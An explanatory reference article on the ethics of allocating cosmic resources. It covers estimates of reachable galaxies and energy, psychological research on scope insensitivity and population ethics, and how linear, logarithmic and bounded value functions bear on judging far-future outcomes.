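# Allocating galaxies, energy and computation: moral judgment at astronomical scale

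## What there is to divide, and how large it is

The allocation of cosmic resources, a topic in moral philosophy and the study of humanity's long-term future, concerns what a civilisation capable of interstellar travel ought to do with the matter, energy and computing power within its reach. No such civilisation exists, as far as anyone knows, but physics already allows rough estimates of what one could use, and philosophers have argued since the early 2000s about what follows from them. Artificial intelligence has renewed the argument, partly because it might bring the technology sooner and partly because AI systems might advise on how to use it, or decide. Human moral habits developed around families, towns and nations, and it is an open question whether they can settle what to do with a billion galaxies.

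### How much of the universe anyone can reach

Space is expanding. Gravity holds neighbouring galaxies together, including the Milky Way and the 54 other members of its Local Group, but the gaps between such groups are growing. In 1998 astronomers found that this growth is speeding up, and they call whatever drives the acceleration dark energy. The acceleration limits how far anything can travel. A spacecraft heading for a distant galaxy has to cross today's gap plus the space that appears in it during the journey, and if the galaxy is far enough away, even light never reaches it.

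In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) calculated that ceiling. He proposed the name "affectable universe" for the part of the universe that anything sent from Earth now could still reach. It is a sphere around the Earth with a radius of 16.5 billion light years, measured in today's distances. The observable universe has a radius of 46.4 billion light years, so the affectable universe makes up only (16.5/46.4)³, or about 4.5%, of its volume. The galaxies in the rest are already permanently out of reach. To count the reachable galaxies, Ord used a 2016 estimate of about 0.0009 galaxies per cube a million light years on a side. He got 17.5 billion, which he rounded to 20 billion because the density is uncertain. These galaxies contain between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars.

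The figure of 20 billion galaxies is an upper limit for travel at the speed of light. Ships that averaged a tenth of that speed would get a tenth as far and so reach a thousandth of the volume, perhaps 20 million galaxies. At less than about 0.2% of light speed, they might never leave the Milky Way. The count also assumes that nobody else has reached these galaxies first.

A more contested assumption, built into the standard cosmological model, ΛCDM, is that dark energy has constant density. If so, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density, called w, equals −1. Ord finds that his conclusions roughly hold for w between −1 and −1/3. If w were above −1/3, there would be no limit on how many galaxies a traveller could eventually reach, although most of their matter might decay before anyone arrived. If w were below −1, expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and even atoms.

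Since he wrote, hints that w changes over time have accumulated. *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes* (Abbott, Adamow and colleagues, 2026) combined the full Dark Energy Survey with other data and found a 3.0 sigma departure from a constant w, which chance alone would produce about once in 370 tries. Leaving out one kind of data at a time gave figures between 2.3 and 3.2 sigma. *SPT-3G D1* (2026), an analysis from the South Pole Telescope, put the preference for changing dark energy below 3 sigma with two of its three supernova samples. *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025* (Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues, 2025) fitted one particular model of fading dark energy and found a 93.8% preference for a future that may end in the universe collapsing. Cosmologists disagree about how seriously to take these hints. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) reports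 that Catherine Heymans of Edinburgh is "very convinced" that the expansion may differ from expectation, while George Efstathiou of Cambridge is confident that the interpretation is wrong.

The figure of 20 billion comes from the standard model. If dark energy is fading, the true number is probably larger, and if the universe were to collapse, there would be limited time to use any of it. Neither possibility seems likely to reduce the quantities to a size that people have dealt with before.

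### An energy ladder

Energy is easier to compare with familiar things than galaxies are. The table runs from the power humanity uses today to the starlight of the whole affectable universe. Most of the figures come from Ord, who extended the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev's scale for ranking civilisations by the power available to them.

| Source | Power in watts | Step up from the row above |
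| --- | --- | --- |
| Human civilisation today | about 10¹³ | |
| Sunlight reaching the Earth | about 2×10¹⁷ | 20,000 times |
| The Sun's whole output | about 3.8×10²⁶ | 2 billion times |
| Starlight of the Milky Way | about 4×10³⁷ | 100 billion times |
| Starlight of the affectable universe | about 4×10⁴⁶ | 1 billion times |

The last step is one billion and not 20 billion, presumably because most galaxies are much smaller and dimmer than the Milky Way.

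Starlight may be a poor guide to how much energy is available. Stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass over their lifetimes, whereas matter that spirals into a black hole gives off 5.7% of its mass as light. A civilisation that learned to feed black holes could therefore get far more energy than one that only collected starlight. But about 98% of all matter is dark matter or gas spread thinly between galaxies, and nobody yet has much idea how to use either.

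### What the energy could run

Thermodynamics limits how much computation a given amount of energy can power. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where T is the computer's temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At body temperature this minimum is about 3×10⁻²¹ joules, and it falls in proportion to the temperature.

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. The Sun's output of 3.8×10²⁶ watts could therefore meet the power needs of about 2×10²⁵ brains, or some 2×10¹⁵ for each of the roughly 8 billion people now alive. In a podcast interview about an economy in which AI does most of the work, Wiblin and Shulman considered a more modest case, harvesting 5 or 10% of the sunlight that reaches Earth. That would supply a million watts per person, enough for 50,000 brain-equivalents each.

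Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, reached nearly the same figure for a star by a different method. He combined estimates that a structure built around one star could perform 10⁴² operations per second and that a brain performs 10¹⁷ or fewer, which gives 10²⁵ brains per star. On these numbers, the stellar computer performs about 2.6×10¹⁵ operations per joule and the brain 5×10¹⁵. Both calculations therefore assume machines about as energy-efficient as brains. This makes their agreement less reassuring than it looks, because if the assumption is wrong, both figures are wrong.

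The Sun's output and the brain's power draw have been measured, and Landauer's principle is well-established theory. Three other claims are guesses about technology: that engineers could surround the Sun with collectors and catch nearly all its light, that they could build hardware that does as much computation per watt as the brain, and that spacecraft could survive millions of years between galaxies and still slow down at the end. Whether a computer on a brain's power budget would have experiences at all is a philosophical question that engineering can't answer.

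The estimates depend heavily on these guesses. Bostrom also gave an estimate for readers who doubt digital minds, in which an average star supports 10¹⁰ biological humans. His digital figure is 10¹⁵ times larger, a difference far greater than the uncertainty about the number of galaxies.

### Who, what for, and when

"Allocating the cosmos" runs together at least three decisions that can come apart.

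If control of 20 billion galaxies were split equally among everyone now alive, each person would get about two and a half. An online essay, *If the stars were given out today*, instead divided 2×10²¹ stars in proportion to present wealth and found that people would get about 4.4 million stars for each dollar they own. These are two of many possible rules, and neither needs the agreement of anyone not yet born.

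Someone who controls two galaxies still has to decide whether to fill them with people living on planets, run digital minds of one kind or another, or leave them alone. Two owners with equal shares but different values could each use their share in a way the other would consider catastrophic.

Each year of delay in departing puts about three more galaxies out of reach. That is one part in 5 billion of the total, so losing 1% would take some 50 million years of delay. Ord concluded that there is little reason to rush, because a year's wait would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of success by even one part in 5 billion.

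Timing also matters after arrival, because Landauer's limit on the energy needed to erase a bit falls with temperature. Radiation left over from the Big Bang keeps empty space at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, and expansion is cooling it. In about 500 billion years it will be a trillion times colder, and a joule could then erase a trillion times as many bits. A civilisation could therefore do more computation by storing its energy until then and computing slowly. Ord presents this as an upper bound, since nobody knows how to build hardware that works at such temperatures and other limits may apply first. He also notes that Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel have questioned how useful the whole approach is.

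The decisions also constrain each other. In about 150 billion years, the expansion of the universe will have cut off every group of galaxies from every other, so no signal can pass between them. If most of the computing happens after that, no one outside a group will be able to inspect its computing or enforce an agreement about it. Anyone who wants a say in how a group uses its energy has to arrange it beforehand, by choosing who goes there and with what aims.

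### From "Astronomical Waste" to AI

Most of the present debate descends from Bostrom's paper, which begins with the lives that delay would prevent. The Virgo Supercluster, the region of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about 10¹³ stars. If each star could support 10²⁵ simulated lives, every century of delay in settling them would mean 10³⁸ fewer lives, or about 10²⁹ fewer every second. If the lives were biological, the loss would still be more than 10¹³ a second. To a utilitarian, who wants the most total well-being, this looks like an overwhelming case for developing technology as fast as possible.

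Bostrom drew the opposite lesson, that safety matters far more than speed. His argument rests on expected value, which is the sum of the values of an option's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If a settled universe has value V, raising the chance of ever getting there by one percentage point adds 0.01 × V. Delay loses some fraction of V, but galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years loses less than 1%. By this reckoning, reducing the risk of extinction, or of some other permanent failure, by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

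The conclusion depends on values as well as physics. It holds only if each additional happy life counts in full, or nearly so, however many there already are, and if future lives are not discounted too steeply for their distance in time. Bostrom also considered a utilitarian whose obligations are mainly to people who exist now or who will exist anyway. If this utilitarian thinks those people have some chance of living long enough to enjoy the results, speed matters again, because those who die of old age first would miss them.

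Later writers have used Bostrom's phrase "astronomical waste" in a different sense. According to the entry *astronomical waste* in an online reference work of the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, they usually mean the loss from failed or flawed expansion, and seldom the loss from delay. The word "flawed" raises a difficulty that delay did not. Nearly everyone can recognise extinction as failure, but calling an expansion flawed requires some standard of what the galaxies should be used for.

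If forecasts like Shulman's are roughly right, AI makes the standard matter sooner. He noted that the rest of the solar system offers about 2 billion times the Earth's energy budget, and that an economy of AI workers and robots could keep building until it used a good part of it. The people or machines making the early decisions might then be close successors of those around today. Some might be AI systems broadly like today's, which learn from vast amounts of human writing and pick up from it, among other things, tendencies to favour some outcomes over others. A government or a company could ask such a system how to divide the solar system's energy, or leave the division to it. The writing it learned from would include science fiction and philosophy about galaxies, but no record of anyone allocating one and living with the result, because no one has ever done so.

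A learned value is a person's or an AI system's disposition, acquired from experience or training data, to prefer some outcomes to others. Examples are a child's insistence on equal slices of cake and a language model's tendency to recommend the option that saves more lives. A learned value gives determinate guidance when it ranks the available options and the ranking does not depend on arbitrary details of how the value was learned or how the question is worded.

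A person who has learned to dislike waste may want to launch at once if she hears that each year spent on Earth loses three galaxies, or thousands of stars a second, but see no reason to hurry if she hears that the yearly loss is one part in 5 billion. Both are accurate descriptions of the same loss. If her answer changes with the wording, her dislike of waste isn't enough to determine when she should set out, even if it is sincere and useful in everyday life.

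## How people judge very large quantities

Economists and psychologists have tested how people's judgments respond to quantity, using more familiar things than galaxies, such as birds, turtles, children in need and, at the upper end, the whole human population. They often find that people judge the importance of a good or harm with little regard to its quantity. This is called scope insensitivity, or sometimes scope neglect or scale insensitivity.

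### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, Exxon and the government expected to argue over what the damage was worth, including damage to wildlife that most Americans would never see. Economists price such losses with contingent valuation, a survey method that estimates how much people value goods simply because they exist (Congressional Research Service, *Natural Resources*). Exxon hired a team to test the method, and *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) reported the results.

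Researchers surveyed 1,205 shoppers at two malls in Georgia in May and June 1991. The questionnaire explained that migratory waterfowl were dying in ponds of waste oil along the Central Flyway, a North American migration route, and that federal rules could make the owners cover the ponds with wire netting. It then asked for the most the household would pay each year, in higher prices, for the nets. Each shopper saw only one estimate of how many birds the nets would save a year. A third read about 2,000, a third read 20,000 and a third read 200,000.

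| Birds saved each year | Share of the flyway's 8.5 million birds, as described | Answers used | Mean payment | Median payment | Mean, linear model | Mean, log model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 | "much less than 1 percent" | 288 | $80 | $25 | $57 | $76 |
| 20,000 | "less than 1 percent" | 286 | $78 | $25 | $58 | $74 |
| 200,000 | "about 2 percent" | 281 | $88 | $25 | $70 | $117 |

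The last two columns are estimates from statistical models that account for factors such as age and whether the person hunted waterfowl. The table leaves out 350 answers, mostly from people who gave no number or who wrote zero as a protest. Desvousges and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between any two groups' raw answers. In the log model, the 200,000-bird group differed from the others, but only marginally. They also calculated that the differences in the linear model would have been significant with samples at least twice as large. The experiment therefore shows that any increase in payment with the number of birds was very small, but it doesn't show that there was none.

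Exxon stood to benefit from a finding that such surveys are unreliable. Kevin Boyle, a member of the team, later wrote that the company did not influence the topics or the methods, and Desvousges recalled expecting the survey to pass the test.

The questionnaire is probably a bigger worry than the funding. "Much less than 1 percent" and "less than 1 percent" sound almost alike, although one number of birds was ten times the other, so anyone who went by the percentages had little reason to answer differently. The shoppers were also all asked to pay for the same nets. In early trials, many people guessed what the programme would cost instead of saying what it was worth to them, and the cost of covering a pond doesn't depend on how many birds land in it. The team added a sentence to discourage such guesses, but it may not have stopped everyone. However, a companion experiment about oil spills,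 which didn't use bird percentages, gave similar results. Households offered about as much to limit the damage from small spills as from spills of every size.

### Carrying the result to 20 billion galaxies

Economists summarise this kind of response with an elasticity, which is roughly the percentage by which payment rises when quantity rises by 1%. For a large change, it is the logarithm of the proportional change in payment divided by the logarithm of the proportional change in quantity. When the number of birds rose a hundredfold, from 2,000 to 200,000, the mean payment rose by 10%, so the elasticity is ln(1.1) / ln(100), or about 0.02.

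If the same elasticity held for galaxies, protecting all 20 billion galaxies in the affectable universe instead of one would multiply payment by (2×10¹⁰)^0.0207, or about 1.63. Someone who would give $100 to protect one galaxy would give about $163 to protect them all.

This figure is unreliable, because the same table supports several others. The medians imply that all the galaxies are worth no more than one, the linear model that they are worth about 2.9 times as much, and the log model about 9 times. The step from 2,000 to 20,000 birds alone implies that they are worth 23% less than one. The $8 difference behind the headline elasticity has a standard error of roughly $15, so the elasticity could easily be zero. The experiment also covered only a hundredfold range, while the extrapolation covers a 20-billion-fold range, for a different good and with payments that have to come out of a household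 budget.

The exercise does illustrate that such a response would help little with allocation. An adviser whose concern for galaxies grew this slowly would give up nearly all of them to make the first slightly more secure.

### Typical images and numbness

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had argued in 1986, on thin evidence, that answers to valuation surveys might not reflect the size of the harm. He and his colleagues later explained the bird result by proposing that people judge by a typical image. Someone who reads about 200,000 drowning birds pictures one exhausted bird with oil on its feathers, and their feeling about that image determines how much they offer to pay. The image is the same for 2,000 birds.

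Paul Slovic and others offer a related explanation based on emotion. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (2024) describes feeling as an on/off system that responds to images and stories but is fairly insensitive to numbers. This would explain why donors often give more when an appeal includes a victim's name and photograph. It also predicts that concern should level off quickly as the number of victims grows, because the feeling is already switched on.

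Slovic's group uses the term "psychophysical numbing" for the way one death seems to matter less when it happens among many others. *Negative Perception of the COVID-19 Pandemic Is Dropping* (2021) reviews several studies of it. One found that fear and anger were more common in news and social media posts that mentioned fewer deaths. This finding is only suggestive, because reports of one death and reports of ten thousand differ in many ways besides the number.

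Some researchers make the stronger claim that concern falls as the number of victims rises, but the evidence for this is weaker. *The effects of embodying wildlife in virtual reality on conservation behaviors* (2022) reports an experiment in which people who watched one sea turtle suffer in virtual reality gave an average of $2.90 to turtle conservation, while those who watched seven gave $1.86. But only 60 people took part, and donation was one of six outcomes. The test statistic implies a p-value of about 0.04, which would not be significant after a strict correction for six tests.

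A much larger experiment, reported in *Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited* (2022), found no such fall. It repeated an experiment by Cameron and Payne, who had proposed that compassion collapses as a group of victims grows because people damp down their own feelings when they expect the group to make demands on them. Nearly 1,200 participants read about one child or several, and either did or did not expect to be asked for help. The position of a question about giving money might have affected the result, but moving the question made no substantial difference.

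In *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk*, Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler (2026) report weaker neural responses to larger numbers of foreign lives at risk or lost. People could respond this way and still firmly believe that more deaths are worse, so the finding is more relevant to how people feel about large numbers than to what they would endorse.

There is stronger evidence that concern levels off as quantities grow than that it collapses. Levelling off is enough to distort judgments about galaxies, because nobody has a typical image of a billion galaxies that differs from their image of one.

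### Seeing the quantities side by side

Each shopper in Georgia saw only one number. In his foreword to the 2010 reissue of the monograph by Desvousges and colleagues, Boyle pointed out that this is harder than choosing in a market, where buyers can usually compare the alternatives. Economists have since moved towards choice experiments, in which each person sees several levels of damage and picks between them. Foster and Mourato compared the two methods and found more sensitivity to scope in the choice experiment. Boyle also cites evidence that choice experiments may overstate what people would pay by more than the older surveys did.

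Comparison helps, unsurprisingly, because someone who sees 2,000 and 200,000 on the same page knows that the number is supposed to matter. But she still doesn't know how much it should matter, and she may focus on the wrong number. Participants in a 2006 study by Bartels preferred saving 225 people out of 300 to saving 230 out of 900. They could compare the totals, but many went by the proportions. The preference weakened when people reflected.

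Human extinction is usually the largest scale that such surveys reach. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction this century would have to be for preventing it to become society's very highest priority. Half of them first answered the same question about a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million. Answering the city question first lowered the median answer for extinction from 20% to 9.5%.

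Counting lives alone would lower the threshold much further, because the world has about 8,000 times as many people as the city. If someone required certainty that the city would be destroyed before giving it top priority, the matching threshold for the world would be 1/8,000, or 0.0125%, even without counting future generations. The comparison moved people's answers in the expected direction, but the median was still 760 times higher than 0.0125%.

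It also didn't change their priorities. When asked to divide limited resources between extinction risks and issues like healthcare or homelessness, both groups answered almost identically, averaging 0.54 and 0.64 on a scale from −3 to +3. In another experiment with 568 people, Coleman and colleagues gave half of them 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value. Most learned to do the calculations, but neither their thresholds nor their priorities changed. They may have been unable to apply the lesson to extinction, or their priorities may rest on something else, such as a duty to people who are suffering now. The experiments don't show which explanation is right.

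### Extinction and near-extinction

The philosopher Derek Parfit devised a thought experiment to test whether people count the future at all. It compares peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. Parfit expected most people to see a bigger difference between the first and second outcomes. He thought the difference between the second and third was far greater, because only the third ends the human future.

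Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked members of the British and American public and Oxford students a version of this question. They replaced war with an unspecified catastrophe and lowered the death toll from 99% to 80% to make recovery more plausible. Participants first ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said which difference was greater, the one between the first and second outcomes or the one between the second and third. The table gives the share who chose the latter and so judged extinction uniquely bad.

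| What participants read | British public | American public | Oxford students |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A catastrophe kills 80% or 100% of people | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| It kills zebras instead | 44% | 35% | |
| It makes people sterile instead | 47% | 29% | |
| It kills people, with a reminder to consider long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | |
| It kills people, and survivors' descendants would enjoy a utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% |

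The zebra and sterilisation versions tested whether sympathy for the dying keeps people from thinking about the future. The results mostly fit that idea, although the American result for sterilisation narrowly missed statistical significance. Reminding people that humanity could have a long future unless everyone died doubled the share, even though the reminder gave them no new fact about how long or how good that future would be.

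The utopia version described a very long future without war, crime or sadness. It is harder to interpret because, unlike the plain version, it also said that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. Some of the jump may come from that loss rather than from the number or happiness of future people.

Schubert and colleagues also tested people who named reducing existential risk, the risk of extinction or of a permanent collapse in humanity's prospects, as their most important cause. Of the 28 who read the plain version and gave the expected ranking, 24 judged extinction uniquely bad. The group was small and self-selected, but the result suggests that people's answers vary with what they have spent time thinking about. Members of the public who did better on a test of reflective thinking were also more likely to agree with Parfit. Schubert and colleagues suggest that careful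 thought might lead others to agree, but the correlation can't establish this, since reflective people may differ in their values too.

Support for preventing extinction also depends on how researchers ask about it. In an American sample of 185 people, Coleman and colleagues found that 62.7% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be "the very highest priority" of governments and society. But 71.4% of the same people said the risk would have to be higher than they thought it was to deserve that priority. At least 34% of the sample must therefore have given both answers. A different sample ranked eight issues and placed extinction sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

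### Are more people better?

Settling galaxies would mean creating enormous numbers of people, so it matters whether people think a larger population is better. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants in total. On average, participants thought it good to create happy people and bad to create unhappy ones. They preferred both populations with more total welfare and populations with higher average welfare.

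These two preferences conflict. Participants favoured adding people to a miserable world if the newcomers were slightly less miserable than those already there, which raises average welfare but makes the total worse. When the researchers prompted them to reflect, participants gave more weight to the total. This shift matters for space settlement because a million copies of a happy galaxy have the same average welfare as one copy but a million times the total.

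Caviola and colleagues also describe an earlier study by the economist Dean Spears, who asked people to rank populations of "10 billion" or "many more". Only 46% put the larger population first when everyone had an excellent life, and 35% when everyone had a good life. When everyone had a bad life, 69% preferred the smaller population. So people respond to scale more readily when it adds suffering than when it adds happiness. Worries about overcrowding on Earth, which some participants mentioned, may have influenced these answers and would have less force for an empty galaxy.

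People weigh suffering heavily in other results as well. In one experiment, Caviola and colleagues described a world of 1,000 people, some as happy as if they were falling in love and the rest as unhappy as if they were being tortured. Participants wanted about 75% of the people to be happy before they judged it better for the world to exist than not. This share may partly reflect a belief that torture is more intense than love. When the happiness and unhappiness were mild and on a symmetrical scale, the required share fell to about 65%.

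People set a far higher bar for creating a new world. *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, from the Center for Reducing Suffering, reports that when researchers asked at what ratio people would press a button to create one, the average answer was about 100 happy people to one unhappy person. A few very large answers can pull up an average like this. But if both figures are roughly right, a galaxy in which 90% of people were happy would be worth having once it existed but not worth settling. David Reinstein of the Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, called the work by Caviola and colleagues "a strong start" and wanted follow-up studies before anyone drew confident conclusions about what people in general believe.

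### The reply from diminishing returns

Perhaps the shoppers made no mistake. People routinely value the tenth of something less than the first, and someone might care a great deal about saving some birds but very little about how many. Caviola and Greene, in *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism*, ask whether the theory or the intuition is at fault when utilitarianism and intuition conflict. A flat response is not necessarily a bias just because a theory that adds up welfare implies a steep one.

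The reply is partly right. A household that would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds can't pay $8,000 a year to save 200,000, so the amount it offers has to level off even if its concern keeps growing. Many goods also have real thresholds. For example, saving the last breeding colony of a species matters more than adding a colony to a species that has thousands.

But diminishing returns of this sort don't fit the bird figures. Suppose the value of waterfowl grows as the square root of the number alive. The flyway had 8.5 million, so the largest loss in the survey was about 2% of them, and a square-root curve is nearly straight over that range. Losing 200,000 birds lowers the square root by 34.5, from about 2,915.5 to 2,881.0, while losing 2,000 lowers it by 0.34, so the larger loss is still about a hundred times worse. Any smoothly flattening curve gives much the same result, unless it bends sharply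 within that 2%.

Diminishing returns could explain payments of $80 and $88 only if they depended on the number of birds *mentioned in the question*, regardless of how many are alive. Someone could sincerely value birds this way, but this explanation is hard to reconcile with the evidence that people's answers change when they see several quantities together or think for longer, since a settled preference about birds should stay the same in both cases.

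### Cutting up the question

Another problem with letting a galaxy's value depend on the quantity in the question is that the total then depends on how the galaxies are grouped. Suppose a parcel's worth is the square root of the number of galaxies it contains. A hundred galaxies judged one at a time are worth 1 each, or 100 in total, but the same hundred judged as a single parcel are worth only 10.

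The difference can reverse a decision. If protecting these galaxies means giving up something else worth 50, a central authority that judges them together compares 10 with 50 and refuses. If a hundred local authorities each judge one galaxy and would each give up 0.5, they compare 1 with 0.5 and accept. The rule, the galaxies and the total sacrifice are the same in both cases. For the 20 billion galaxies in the affectable universe, the total value is 20 billion if they are judged one by one and about 141,000 if they are judged together.

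There is no natural unit for dividing the universe into parcels. Someone could use stars, galaxies, or the gravitationally bound groups that expansion will eventually isolate, and each choice would give a different total value. A rule that values parcels separately and adds the results gives the same total for every division only if a parcel of *a* + *b* galaxies is always worth as much as a parcel of *a* galaxies plus a parcel of *b* galaxies. But then *n* galaxies are worth exactly *n* times as much as one, so the returns no longer diminish.

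One way to keep diminishing returns is to hold a running total. The first galaxy is worth 1, the second adds √2 − 1, or about 0.41, and the hundredth adds about 0.05. The hundred together are worth 10, however they are grouped. Some moral theories have this structure, but it requires a count of what already exists, and people answering a survey question seem not to keep one. For galaxies, the count may be impossible to obtain. The first galaxy humans settle adds 1 if no other civilisation has settled any, but less than four millionths if others have already settled 20 billion, perhaps in regions that no signal from Earth can reach.

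## How value grows with resources on different moral views

A value function is a rule that converts a quantity of resources into an amount of value. One example is the square root of a running total of galaxies. Philosophers who write about the long-term future mostly argue about three kinds of value function, in which value grows in proportion to resources, grows ever more slowly but without limit, or levels off below a ceiling.

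### Three curves

Let x be the number of galaxies that a civilisation puts to equally good use, and v(x) the value they produce. On a linear view, v(x) = x, so twice the galaxies produce twice the value. Total utilitarianism is the standard example. On a logarithmic view, v(x) = ln(1 + x), and once x is large, every doubling adds about the same amount. On a bounded view, value cannot exceed some fixed limit. A simple bounded function is v(x) = 1 − e^(−x), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. The first galaxy adds 0.63, the second 0.23 and the third 0.09.

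| Value function | Value of 20 billion galaxies compared with one | Chance of 20 billion galaxies (otherwise nothing) that is as good as one for certain | Galaxies needed for half the value of 20 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear, x | 20 billion times | 1 in 20 billion | 10 billion |
| Logarithmic, ln(1 + x) | about 34 times | 2.9% | about 141,000 |
| Bounded, 1 − e^(−x) | about 1.6 times | 63% | about 0.7 |

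The linear row is the same for any unit, but the other two rows depend on the unit chosen. Suppose x counts stars, and the 20 billion galaxies contain 10²² of them. On the logarithmic view, all the galaxies together are only 1.9 times as good as an average one, and on the bounded view the difference is too small for a calculator to display. If x instead counts blocks of 20 billion galaxies, the bounded view makes all of them about 12.6 billion times as good as one, which is close to the linear answer of 20 billion. We can therefore conclude little about galaxies from the claim that value is "logarithmic" or "bounded" until we know the unit.

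When resources are measured in galaxies, all three curves are almost identical near zero. At a thousandth of a galaxy, the logarithmic and bounded values are only 0.05% below the linear one. Everything humans have ever built used far less than that, so nobody could have learned from experience which of the three they favour.

### Gambles against extinction

*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, uses gambles to define what it means for one future to be "twice as good" as another. It gives extinction a value of 0 and the "best feasible future" a value of 1. The best feasible future is at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. Any other future has value p if getting it for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with probability p of the best feasible future and extinction otherwise. The essay calls a future "mostly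 great" if its value is above 0.5 and a "eutopia" if it is above 0.9.

They then ask how likely a mostly-great future is if humanity survives but people try no harder than today to bring about the very best outcomes. They call a moral view "fussy" if it implies that such a future is very unlikely, say below 1%, and "easygoing" if it counts a wide range of futures as nearly the best.

Moorhouse and MacAskill's test case is a "common-sense utopia". A hundred billion people are alive at any time, all very happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, the Earth is a natural paradise, and animals and digital minds hardly suffer. If this future is worth less than 0.5, a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction is better than getting this utopia for certain. Most people would probably find that very hard to accept. Moorhouse and MacAskill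 agree that their conclusion isn't intuitively obvious, but they think the intuition against it is mistaken. On a linear view, a common-sense utopia around one of the 10²² stars that humanity could reach is worth about 10⁻²², even if nobody could use that star better.

To measure the value of every future with a single number, the person making the judgments must be able to rank any two gambles, a requirement called completeness. Her rankings must also satisfy the other standard axioms of expected utility theory, which are transitivity, continuity and independence. Suppose she prefers a guaranteed common-sense utopia to a 20% chance of a universe full of blissful digital minds, and prefers a 95% chance of that universe to the utopia, but can't rank the two options at probabilities in between. Then the utopia has no exact value for her, and there is no answer to whether it is mostly great.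 In *Better Futures*, the collected edition of the series that includes the essay, MacAskill (2025) calls completeness "a very substantive assumption" and leaves the effects of dropping it to future work. He also notes that Erik Carlson has shown that some incomplete rankings still allow measurement on a ratio scale.

The gambles also can't distinguish between two reasons for refusing the coin toss. One person may think that extra galaxies add little value. Another may think that a million galaxies are a million times as good as one, but hate to see everyone's survival depend on a coin. Moorhouse and MacAskill partly allow for this by saying that a gamble can be the better prospect and still be wrong to choose, perhaps because it is wrong to take large risks with other people's lives. But if the second person also *hopes* that nobody takes the gamble, the definition gives her a curved value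 function like the first person's.

### Nearly everything, in nearly the best way

Scale is one of two reasons that linear views are fussy. On a linear view, each parcel of resources adds value independently of the others, so an ideal society that filled the Milky Way but left the rest of the affectable universe empty would achieve one part in 20 billion of the possible value.

The other reason is efficiency. Since parcels contribute independently, some arrangement of matter and energy must yield the most value per unit of resources, and the best future repeats it as often as possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill don't claim to know what this arrangement is, but it could be a planet with a very long history, or a short experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. A future's value, as a fraction of the best possible, is then roughly the share of resources used multiplied by the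 efficiency of that use relative to the best arrangement. A civilisation that used 80% of the galaxies at 60% of the best efficiency would achieve 48% of the best possible value, just short of a mostly great future.

The difficulty depends on how much better the best use of resources is than the likely uses. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it is much better, because many distributions have fat tails, in which a few cases far exceed the rest, as with wealth, city sizes and scientific citations. As evidence about experiences, they quote Bertrand Russell, who wrote of giving up years of life for hours of love, and Fyodor Dostoevsky, who wrote of giving up years for the seconds of bliss that came with his epilepsy, though they suspect both men of exaggerating. They also cite a survey by Gómez-Emilsson and Percy in which more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least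 twice as intense as their second most intense.

This is weak evidence about galaxies, because we can learn very little from two remembered experiences about how much better an engineered mind could feel than a human one, and even less from the sizes of cities. The argument that most of the many possible ways to arrange matter are worthless is more persuasive, although a civilisation wouldn't choose among them at random.

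Moorhouse and MacAskill add that uncertainty about whether the distribution has a fat tail is enough, because the expected distribution should then have one. They are right about the expected distribution, but its fat tail doesn't make a mostly-great future unlikely. Someone who is 90% confident that ordinary good uses of resources are more than half as efficient as the best should expect a mostly-great future if civilisation uses nearly all the galaxies.

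In a footnote in his collected edition, MacAskill considers whether returns might diminish even for a classical utilitarian. A civilisation might try to create infinite value, or to bargain with distant civilisations or with whoever might be running our world as a simulation. It would try the most promising approaches first, so it would achieve less with later galaxies. MacAskill replies that the target would still be narrow, because the civilisation would have to pursue something very specific and unusual.

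### Five factors multiplied together

Some people care little about sheer size and still think that one mistake could ruin a future. A society might treat digital minds as property, ban the most valuable kinds of experience, or fill space with blissful beings who have no knowledge or friendship. Moorhouse and MacAskill represent this with a toy model in which the value of the future is a product:

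V = f₁ × f₂ × … × f_N

Each factor is an independent random number, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Its average is 0.5, but the expected product of N factors is 2^(−N), which halves with every factor added. With five factors, the expected product is about 0.03, a future that beats three quarters of the others scores 0.034, and one that beats 99.9% of them scores 0.48. High values on most factors don't help much if one is close to 0. In one example, six factors average 0.78 but one of them is 0.03, and the product is 0.021.

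The essay defines the best feasible future at the 99.99th percentile but uses the 99.9th in this model. The 99.9th-percentile benchmark is 0.48, so a mostly-great future has to score above 0.24, and about 1.5% of futures do. At the 99.99th percentile, the benchmark is about 0.64 and the threshold is 0.32, which only 0.6% of futures exceed. By the suggested 1% standard, the model is therefore fussy at the 99.99th percentile but not at the 99.9th.

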